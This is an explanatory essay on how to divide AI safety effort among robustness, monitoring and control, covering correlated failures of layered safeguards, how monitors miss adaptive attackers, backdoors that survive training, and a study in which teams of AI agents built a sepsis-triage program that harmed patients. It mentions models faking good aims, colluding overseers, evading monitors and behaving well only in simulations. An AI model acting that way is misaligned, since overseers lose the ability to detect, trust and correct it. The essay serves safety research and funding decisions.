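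The one-to-one match between fields and factors also depends on using "control" to mean alignment. If "control" means safety without trust, it mainly reduces exposure, which the mapping assigns to monitoring.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The equation is only notional, as Hendrycks and Mazeika say. The sum above works only if each number stays the same when another changes, and there are good reasons to expect that it won't.

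Suppose that 80 of the 100 attempts come from amateurs and 20 from experts. Monitoring misses 8 amateurs and 12 experts, or 20 attempts in all. The amateurs fail anyway and one in six of the experts succeeds, so there are still 2 disasters. A better monitor catches every amateur and 10 of the experts. It misses half as many attempts as before, but all 10 come from experts, and they cause about 1.7 disasters. Halving exposure has removed only a sixth of the risk, because 8 of the 10 extra attempts it caught came from amateurs, who would have failed anyway.

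Monitoring also lowers exposure only if someone acts on what it finds. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that ought to be blocked. One of the checks, a language model acting as a judge, let 8 of them run and referred 47 to a human reviewer. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops all 47, but 9.8% if nobody is there to review them.

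Attackers can respond to whichever factor the defenders lower. Sometimes this helps. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that when vulnerabilities are removed, attacks require more resources, so fewer people try. If better safeguards halved the success rate in the first example and a quarter of the attackers gave up, there would be 75 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.75 disasters, fewer than if the number of attackers had stayed the same. But if nobody gave up and the attackers worked harder at avoiding detection, so that monitoring missed 30% of them, there would be 1.5.

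Even the vulnerability of a fixed system depends on the kind of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around a small open model. One of them, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, cut the success rate of an automated attack from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard, so putting 3% into the equation would have understated the vulnerability by a factor of about six.

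Some methods also change several factors at once. Anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example, identifies hazards, reduces operators' exposure to them, and can trigger a fail-safe. Two fields can also work on the same problem. Developers can harden a scoring system against gaming or monitor for the odd behaviour that tends to accompany gaming, and Hendrycks recommends both. The mapping is still a fair guide to what each field mostly does, but you can't tell everything a project will change from its label.

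### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers have a more basic objection, that safety does not divide into parts. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on accident prevention for decades, told MIT News (*Q&A with Nancy Leveson*) that engineers wrongly learn to treat reliability and safety as the same thing. Accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed.

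*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals. The software's engineers had been told to expect such signals on landing, so the software treated them as a sign of landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Similarly, examining one valve in a plant may show that the valve is reliable, but it can't show whether the plant is safe.

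Something similar could happen with an AI agent. A monitor might flag the agent's suspicious work for review on a Friday evening, while the agent has permission to continue unless somebody objects. Both the monitor and the permission rule would be working as designed. A more accurate monitor would not help, because nobody would be in the office to object until Monday.

Dulac and colleagues are particularly sceptical of backups. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The Challenger space shuttle had a second O-ring behind the first, which helped persuade managers that a cold-weather launch was safe. When the first ring failed, it caused the second to fail too.

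Hendrycks and Mazeika accept much of this. They cite Leveson, call safety "an emergent property", and argue against requiring every project to show that its work directly prevents a failure. Safety culture, budgets and competitive pressure all contribute to accidents without being the "root cause" of any. The same paper therefore contains both the mapping and the main objection to it. The objection is decisive against treating the risk equation as a description of how accidents happen, but weaker against using the equation to ask what a project is for.

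The systems view also leaves room for working on individual parts. Dulac and colleagues recommend monitoring, designing for controllability, and replacing hazardous materials with safer ones, which is the example Hendrycks and Mazeika use to illustrate reducing a hazard. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to designers who deliberately divided the airspace into sectors with limited handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Designers can therefore build in some separation between parts, but they shouldn't assume it already exists.

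It is hard to say how much a full systems analysis would improve on the usual checklist for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that system safety engineering has had only limited use on the most advanced AI.

### How the fields depend on one another

Monitoring depends on robustness because a detector is no use against someone who can fool it. One safeguard that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a probe of the model's activations. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe rated the harmful one as more suspicious 93% of the time. A developer who looked only at that figure would have counted the probe as a working layer, but it blocked none of the prompts that the automated attack produced.

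Intervention usually depends on monitoring, since people can't halt an agent for misbehaviour they don't know about. Permission limits are the exception, as in the live database case.

Alignment depends on both of the other fields. Developers need scoring systems that a model can't easily game during training, and they need monitoring to find which bad behaviors remain after training so they can correct them in the next version.

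Better alignment leaves monitors with less dangerous behavior to detect, so a larger share of their alarms are false. In the earlier example, the first check flagged 9.5 of a service's 10 dangerous sessions a day, along with 10,000 harmless ones. If better training cut the dangerous sessions to 1 a day, the check would still flag about 10,000 harmless ones, and the share of flags that are real would fall from about 1 in 1,050 to about 1 in 10,500.

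Suppose that before the improvement, reviewers acted on every real flag, so the only dangerous sessions that got through were the 0.5 a day that the check missed. Afterwards, bored by false alarms, they dismiss half of the real flags. The check then misses 0.05 dangerous sessions a day and the reviewers dismiss another 0.475, for a total of 0.525. The service is slightly less safe than before, despite a tenfold improvement in alignment. Reviewers may not become that careless, but a company could get the same result if it cut its monitoring team because its model was better aligned.

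### How they interfere

Work in one field can also make another field's job harder. Hardening a model that has learned the wrong goal, for example, could make it more difficult to correct. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which training on human ratings, training on examples of good answers, and adversarial training together failed to remove a backdoor from a model. The experiment is evidence that a robustness method can leave a bad behaviour in place, but not that the method makes the behaviour harder to remove.

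Dung and Mai also worry that training on a model's internal representations could teach the model to deceive better, the same problem that arises from training against a monitor's verdicts.

Combining safeguards also increases false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the results for each safeguard alone that their full stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. No company could sell such a system without loosening or removing some layers, and the security figures for the full stack would then no longer apply.

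Limits on what an agent may do can interfere with monitoring too. An agent that sticks to its assigned task is less likely to do damage, but also less likely to look for problems elsewhere or fix the ones it sees. A study from November 2026 found this effect in teams of AI agents.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, giving both the same jobs. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

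No program can meet both goals. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. To catch 95% of them, a program must treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 even if it treats nobody else. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents sacrifice. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message each other.

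The teams sacrificed far more safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases, by about 59 percentage points, than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap seemed to grow with ability on this task, but a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on another. On the other programming job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

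To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than its single agents did. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Controlling statistically for the three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. The researchers call the cause "diffusion of responsibility", a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help.

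Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Giving the agents a group chat did not reliably close it either. In the best remedy, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. This raised the sepsis score by about 32 points over the ordinary team, but only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, because it did not lead them to test more or discover more harm.

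The evidence for this explanation has several limitations. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The statistical analysis shows a correlation between checking and safety but doesn't establish that one caused the other. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic. The harm from a cheap but careless sepsis program is also much smaller than a global catastrophe.

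The gap is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for the mapping, because a hazard that was a property of the model should have been the same in both arrangements. The study also illustrates Leveson's point. Each programmer could do a reasonable job on one module and stay within the bounds of the task, as developers usually want, yet the finished program could still be one that a single agent would have rejected.

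### The arithmetic of defence in depth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of layered protection that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for several layers is that, if they fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their individual chances of missing it. With three such layers that each miss 10% of attacks, that chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

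Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a flaw in a model that all three layers use. The shared cause occurs 5% of the time and defeats every layer at once. In the other 95% of cases, each layer must fail about 5.3% of the time on its own to bring its total to 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent layers. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The table gives the result for other shares, and for ten layers instead of three.

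| Share of each layer's failures from the shared cause | All three layers fail | All ten layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If even one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, three layers fail together twice as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the chance that all ten layers fail together rises from one in 10 billion to one in a thousand. Adding layers cannot push the risk below the frequency of the shared cause. If half of all failures have a shared cause, layers four to ten barely reduce the risk.

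Shared causes of failure can be mundane. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off three newly installed plugs. The engines were separate but shared the same maintenance. AI safeguards might similarly share a base model, training data, or one person with the authority to switch everything off.

### Failures that alignment techniques share

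Dung and Mai asked how far this problem affects alignment research. They took seven alignment techniques and judged under which of seven conditions each might fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. In learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable model. The table compares these with debate between AI systems and with representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty. The table is based on Dung and Mai's written discussion. A "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

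| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good aims | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on one narrow bad habit spreads to other behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
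| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training fails to carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three easy techniques are nearly identical, so a company that uses all of them has less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering cover each other's weaknesses much better, and both clearly fail together only when good behaviour in training doesn't carry over beyond it. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

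The other two techniques have larger drawbacks. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own, but would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result. This takes a great deal of human labour. Both techniques avoid several of the shared problems, but companies racing each other are unlikely to adopt them because of these drawbacks.

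A technique that fails often can be worth more than one that fails rarely, if its failures are unrelated to those of the safeguards already in place. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second one fails on exactly the same occasions, both still fail together 10% of the time. If the second instead fails half the time, but independently of the first, both fail together only 5% of the time.

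Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. A "yes" means that a condition could defeat a technique, but it does not indicate how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it. Two techniques with the same column of answers might still fail on different occasions.

They also left out monitoring, control and most robustness research, so the table cannot show whether the three fields fail together. Some rows do apply more widely. A model that fakes good aims would try to deceive monitors as well as trainers, collusion would undermine any arrangement in which one AI watches another, and a sudden jump in ability would outpace both human and AI overseers. Permission limits look more independent because they don't require anyone to judge a model's aims or the quality of its work, though a capable enough model could still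 break through them.

### How to measure independence

Testing two safeguards separately cannot show whether they fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a simple measure of this for AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. The measure is the share of cases in which both fail, divided by the share expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, a higher ratio means they tend to fail together, and a lower ratio means each tends to catch what the other misses.

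In Yang's experiment, two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, nearly five times the rate of about 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A filter made of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The filter and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

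Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate here is the geometric mean of the layers' individual rates. The two judges are equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge are equivalent to about 2.1. The three-layer system above, with half its failures shared, is also equivalent to only 1.3. If referrals to a human count as misses, all four judges together are equivalent to 1.65 layers. Using judges from different companies helped little.

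Adding an extra pack of rules cut the filter's miss rate by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. Testing the filter alone would have shown a clear improvement. Even when two safeguards make independent errors, a weak one still lets through much of what the other misses. The filter missed 53% of a set of unfamiliar cases, and at that rate it would let through about half of its partner's misses.

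Two checks can fail together even if they have no flaw in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem expresses this as

P(both fail) = average failure rate of A × average failure rate of B + covariance

where the covariance is positive if A and B tend to struggle with the same cases. Say that half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and that two checks each miss 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they both miss ½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.18² = 1.64% of cases instead of 1%. A shared model or shared training data can make this worse. Ghanem cites research which found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, a bad sign for plans in which AI systems oversee each other.

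Layers whose failures are correlated can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification, but used AI agents to write them. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. But combining the programs in groups of three and taking a majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups made no errors. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which more programs would not fix.

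An attacker complicates the measurement. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often confuse: whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard when the attacker tailors the wording to each one, whether the same wording gets past both, and what an attacker achieves against the complete system. Answering one doesn't answer the others. In their tests, predictions based on the individual safeguards understated the attacker's success rate against the complete system in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They used small, old models, so the figures may not apply to current systems, but the reason for testing the complete system still does.

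The same approach could work across the three fields. A company could stage many simulated incidents, let each one run to the end, and record whether the model attempted the harmful act, whether the monitor flagged it, whether someone responded in time and whether the limits held. The record would show which failures tend to happen together, and the company could repeat the exercise with attackers who know how the defences work.

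Such tests need many incidents. To be 95% confident that all the layers fail together less than 0.1% of the time, a company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single joint failure. With 560 cases, Yang detected no link between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. Yang's test also had no attacker who adapted to the defences. And a model that recognises a simulation may behave well in all 3,000 trials, and the company would then learn very little about how its layers would fail in real use.

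## How to reason about dividing effort among the three fields

The three fields depend on one another, so a funder needs a research portfolio that covers all three, meaning a set of projects and the share of money and labour that each gets. To choose well, it has to look at the marginal return, which is the risk reduction from the next unit of money or labour. A field can have an excellent record and still be a poor choice for the next grant, because its marginal return can be much lower than its average return. Suppose the first £10 million spent on jailbreak defences cut a risk from 10% to 2%, and another £10 million would cut it to 1.5%. The average return is 8 percentage points per £10 million, but the marginal return is only half a point.

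### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend choosing problems by three criteria. Importance is the amount of risk that would disappear if researchers made substantial progress. Neglectedness is how underexplored a problem is. They expect a problem to be neglected if it lies outside most researchers' skills, concerns rare events or the far future, or doesn't seem respectable. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would probably bring. They take it as a sign of tractability if researchers are improving on measurable benchmarks for the problem.

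In a 2022 post, Hendrycks and a co-author rated a list of problems on each criterion with one to three dots. These are some of the ratings:

| Problem | Field | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | Monitoring | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Calibration | Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden functions | Monitoring | 3 | 2 | 2 |
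| Transparency | Monitoring | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Honesty | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding excess power | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | Alignment | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Seven of the eight get the top rating for importance, so importance hardly affects the ranking. The ranking depends mostly on neglectedness, which is also the rating that goes out of date fastest. According to the post, honesty would soon become less neglected.

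The dots are not quantities either. The post estimates that calibration had perhaps half an order of magnitude more researchers than anomaly detection, or about three times as many. Their ratings differ by one dot, which anyone multiplying the dots together would treat as a factor of two.

Neglect can be a sign that a problem is hard to work on. In 2022 nobody was working on AI systems that do moral philosophy, possibly because nobody knew how to start. The criteria can also count the same advantage twice. According to the post, plenty of easy progress is available on power-seeking "since almost no work has been performed in this area", so the lack of work counts towards both the problem's neglectedness and its tractability.

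Ratings of whole fields hide neglected topics within them. Adversarial robustness gets one dot for neglectedness, but according to the post, academics rarely study it in large systems because they lack the computing power, and few people work on attacks whose form isn't known in advance. A project on either topic could be a better use of money than an average project in a neglected field. The ratings also cover each problem separately, so they don't show how much one depends on another.

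### Counting halvings

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, took a more mathematical approach to a broader question. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and rebuild. The probability *p* that a particular danger causes extinction is

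p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, *g* is the chance that the resulting catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1, so *p* is 1%. Lowering *c* by 0.1 halves *p* to 0.5%, but lowering *g* by the same amount reduces *p* only to 0.8%. Halving any of the three halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability the available money can halve the most times.

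They conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all three layers, because once people have made the easiest improvements in one layer, extra money does more good in another. One exception is a large asteroid impact, which causes global damage almost at once. This makes *g* close to 1 and very hard to reduce, so the money should go to prevention and resilience. A small budget may also run out before it makes sense to move on from the first layer.

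These layers don't match robustness, monitoring and control, because the layers follow one another in time and resilience is closer to systemic safety. The arithmetic applies to the three fields only to the extent that their failures are independent, and often they aren't. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left out interactions between layers and did not say how to divide money between different dangers, but they suggested extending their model by giving each danger its own probabilities and choosing formulas for how spending changes them.

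### An invented example

A small model of this kind shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. All the numbers are invented. Past spending is 50 units on robustness, 20 on monitoring and 10 on control, and a funder has 40 new units. If it gives *r* units to robustness, *m* to monitoring and *k* to control, the remaining risk is the current risk divided by

(1 + r/50) × (1 + m/20) × (1 + k/10)

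Under this formula, doubling the total effort ever put into a field halves the risk. Halving the current risk would take 50 more units of effort in robustness, 20 in monitoring or 10 in control. The first new unit would cut the risk by about 2%, 5% or 9% respectively.

| New units for robustness, monitoring and control | Share of the risk left |
|---|---|
| 40, 0, 0 | 56% |
| 25, 10, 5 (in proportion to past spending) | 30% |
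| An equal split | 20% |
| 0, 0, 40 | 20% |
| 0, 15, 25 | 16% |

The best split gives nothing to robustness, 15 units to monitoring and 25 to control. Monitoring and control then have 35 units each, and another unit would be equally useful in either. It would be less useful in robustness, which already has 50. Robustness would receive new money only if the funder had more than 70 units to give.

Giving robustness nothing makes sense only if past work keeps its value. If new attacks made half of the past robustness work useless, the best split of the new units would be about 7 for robustness, 12 for monitoring and 22 for control. The fields are also equally tractable in the formula, meaning that doubling spending on any of them has the same effect. If doubling robustness spending cut the risk to an eighth instead of a half, robustness should get 22 of the new units, monitoring 4 and control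 14, even though robustness would still be the least neglected field.

Now suppose there are two separate risks of equal size: people misusing AI, and AI systems with bad aims of their own. Robustness reduces only misuse, control reduces only misalignment, and monitoring reduces both. Each risk starts at 1, so the total starts at 2. (The figures are rounded, so they don't always add up exactly.)

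| New units for robustness, monitoring and control | Misuse left | Misalignment left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 15, 25 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 5, 15, 20 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 0, 20, 20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0, 32, 8 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The split that was best for a single risk is no longer best when there are two. Moving 5 units from control to robustness lowers the total risk from 0.73 to 0.71, although the same move would have increased the single risk. Halving the single risk was equally valuable whichever field achieved it, but control now reduces only misalignment risk, which is already small, while misuse makes up more than three quarters of the remaining risk. The move raises misalignment risk by 17% and lowers misuse risk by 9%, and the total falls because misuse risk is more than three times as large.

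Moving the 5 units to monitoring is better still, because monitoring reduces both risks. The best split is about 0 units for robustness, 32 for monitoring and 8 for control. But the assumption that monitoring reduces both risks is generous, since the case for monitoring is weaker against a model that can evade it. If monitoring reduced only misuse and not misalignment, the best split would be about 0, 21 and 19.

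### When nobody knows which danger is greatest

Suppose instead that only one of the two dangers is real, and that a funder considers them equally likely. The expected risk is then half the total in the last example, so the same split, 0, 32 and 8, is best. A funder who bet on misalignment by choosing 0, 15 and 25 would leave 16% of the risk if the bet was right and 57% if it was wrong, an average of 37%. The 0, 32 and 8 split leaves 21% and 38% in the same two cases, an average of 30%.

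Funders can hedge through their combined portfolio rather than each spreading its own money. A small foundation can therefore specialise in one danger, provided that others cover the rest and somebody keeps track of the overall portfolio.

### How much time there is

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about when very capable systems will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to say precisely when AI will start to transform the world. He thinks this matters for what individuals do, and even more for the mix of work they do together. Some researchers can prepare for an early arrival while others start projects that will be useful only if it comes late.

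In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord examined which work is worth more when people do it early. People working long before an event know less about it and may prepare for the wrong thing. But it's easier to set a course early than to change it later, and early efforts to build skills or grow a field have time to produce results. Some research also has steps that must be done in sequence (serial depth), so hiring more people late can't replace starting early.

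If one project would cut the risk by 10% within a year, and another would cut it by 40% but needs six yearly experiments in a row, the better choice depends on how likely it is that dangerous systems are more than six years away. If that chance is 30%, the slow project cuts the risk by an expected 12% and is the better choice. If the chance is 20%, the expected cut is only 8%, and the fast project is better.

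Each of the three fields includes some work that should start early and some that has to come later. Patching a jailbreak in a particular model has to wait until that model exists. Keeping models' reasoning readable is more urgent, because if companies switch to designs that reason in internal numbers, they may be unwilling to switch back. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the Internet as a warning, since many of its early protocols ignored security and this still causes problems. They also cite an old estimate for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions happen early in a system's development. That figure comes from other technologies, so it supports starting early in general but is little help in choosing which AI research to start with.

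Hendrycks and Mazeika add that governments and companies in a crisis tend to use ideas that are already available. This is a reason to finish some tools well before anyone wants them, even if that means being a little nearsighted.

### What companies will pay for anyway

An outside funder should also ask what would happen without its grant. If a company would have done the same work anyway, or cuts its own budget by the amount of the grant, the grant achieves nothing. In the example with a single risk, suppose companies will add 30 units to robustness and 10 to monitoring whatever the funder does. The funder should then put none of its own 40 units into robustness, 10 into monitoring and 30 into control.

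Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation, and making their products more useful. All three give companies good reason to work on robustness, since customers don't want an erratic system and high-stakes uses require a dependable one. Companies may also keep this work secret so that attackers can't learn from it, in which case counting papers makes robustness look more neglected than it is. Companies have less incentive to research ways to reduce power-seeking, because of the commercial drawbacks.

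Such forecasts need regular updates. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted models among 80 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. But they did not list the topic among the areas they expected companies to keep neglecting, and by 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind were monitoring their own agents for signs of sabotage. A funder who still relied on the 2024 count would overestimate how neglected the topic is.

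Outside funders should sometimes pay for work that companies already do. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has an incentive to design safety tests that its own models will pass, and that its contractors may have the same incentive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that business incentives increasingly shape leading companies' research priorities. An independent test of a company's monitoring can therefore be valuable even if the company spends far more on monitoring than the tester does.

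### Does each extra nine keep its value?

A funder also needs to know when enough work has been done in a field. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that adding nines of reliability against existential risk (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns", because each added nine makes survival time ten times longer. The table shows whether this holds under three ways of counting the benefit.

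| Yearly risk from AI | Average survival time if AI is the only risk | Average survival time with another 0.1% yearly risk | Chance of surviving a century if AI is the only risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 91 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 500 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 909 years | 99% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 990 years | 99.9% |

If AI is the only risk, the claim is if anything too weak, because each nine adds ten times as many years as the one before. The claim can hold even after allowing for the effort each nine takes. Under the formula in the invented example, cutting the risk tenfold through robustness alone would take 450 new units, and doing it again would take 4,500, so the years gained per unit would stay the same.

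With a second source of risk, the first two nines each add 409 years, but the third adds only 81, because by then the other risk is what ends civilisation. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, makes the related argument that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because higher remaining risks shorten the future that any one success protects.

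People who mainly care about the next hundred years should also expect steeply diminishing returns, because the three nines add about 54, 9 and 1 percentage points to the chance of survival over that period. The same is true if most of the danger lies in a single event, such as the first time a company runs a system that humans could not stop. Raising the chance of surviving that event from 90% to 99% adds 9 points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9.

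So the claim is right if the risk is constant, continues for a very long time and is the only serious one, and if we value distant centuries as much as this one. It's a good reply to anyone who thinks one or two nines are enough for an existential risk, but a poor guide to dividing a budget, because a first nine from monitoring or control may cost less than a fourth from robustness.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

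The reasoning so far assumes that safety research only reduces risk, but some safety research also makes models more capable in general. For example, training a model on users' preferences makes it smarter as well as better behaved, because users prefer smart models. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality, and they don't consider greater capability bad in itself. A more capable model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if somebody misuses it or it has bad aims.

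They advise researchers to measure both how much a method improves a safety score and how much it improves general ability, such as accuracy at labelling ordinary pictures. In a 2023 talk, Hendrycks mocked the practice of training a model on ten times more data, seeing its anomaly detection score rise along with its other scores, and announcing progress on safety.

Suppose that in past models the safety score rose by 1 point for every 2 points of general ability. A method that adds 5 points of safety and 10 of ability then achieves only what ordinary progress would have, while one that adds 3 points of safety and none of ability improves safety beyond that trend. Much of the research in the three fields can do this. Work on anomaly detection, for example, usually leaves the model unchanged and looks for a better way to score its inputs, and a better detector of hidden functions doesn't make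 a model better at programming.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that the most cautious researchers avoid externalities altogether, which seems too strict as a general rule. A method that added 20 points of safety and 10 of ability would beat the trend by 15 points, and it would be odd to prefer the one that beats it by 3. They also argue that safety researchers needn't work on general ability because so many others already do. But if the field is that crowded, a small accidental contribution does little harm, since somebody else would probably have made it soon. The worry is more serious for methods that spread through the industry. As Delaney and colleagues note, learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and also made models much more helpful.

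### The "Safetywashing" study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether common safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. Then they correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

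| What the benchmark rewards | Field | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral judgements | Alignment | 82% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | Alignment | 81% |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games | Alignment | −46% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Alignment | −67% |
| Understanding sentences chosen to fool older models | Robustness | 82% |
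| Resisting automated jailbreaks | Robustness | −43% |
| Accurate probabilities, by the Brier score | Monitoring | 96% |
| Accurate probabilities, by calibration error | Monitoring | 20% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were largely measuring ability. A company could therefore safetywash by training a bigger model and advertising its higher scores as progress on safety.

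The results differ within fields and do not favour one field over the others. In robustness, scores on older language tests rose with ability, while resistance to jailbreaks got slightly worse. The study left out most of monitoring, including anomaly detection, hidden functions and transparency.

The last two rows, where the comparison is with accuracy on a knowledge test instead of the combined ability score, show how the choice of score can decide the result. A forecaster who always says 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 90% and is right nine times out of ten. But the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds to calibration error a term that, for a calibrated forecaster, equals the average of *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the stated confidence. The first forecaster therefore gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.09, only because the second knows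 more.

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers can leave it to ordinary progress and work on problems that will persist or get worse. This is sensible, but the correlations between capability and safety scores need careful interpretation. On tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, scored so that ignorance counts as safe, the correlation was −88% because more capable models know more. It is not evidence that their safeguards are worse. Another test they criticise, a set of very hard science questions, was meant for experiments on whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. A high correlation means that the model's own score is a bad measure of safety, but those experiments can still be useful.

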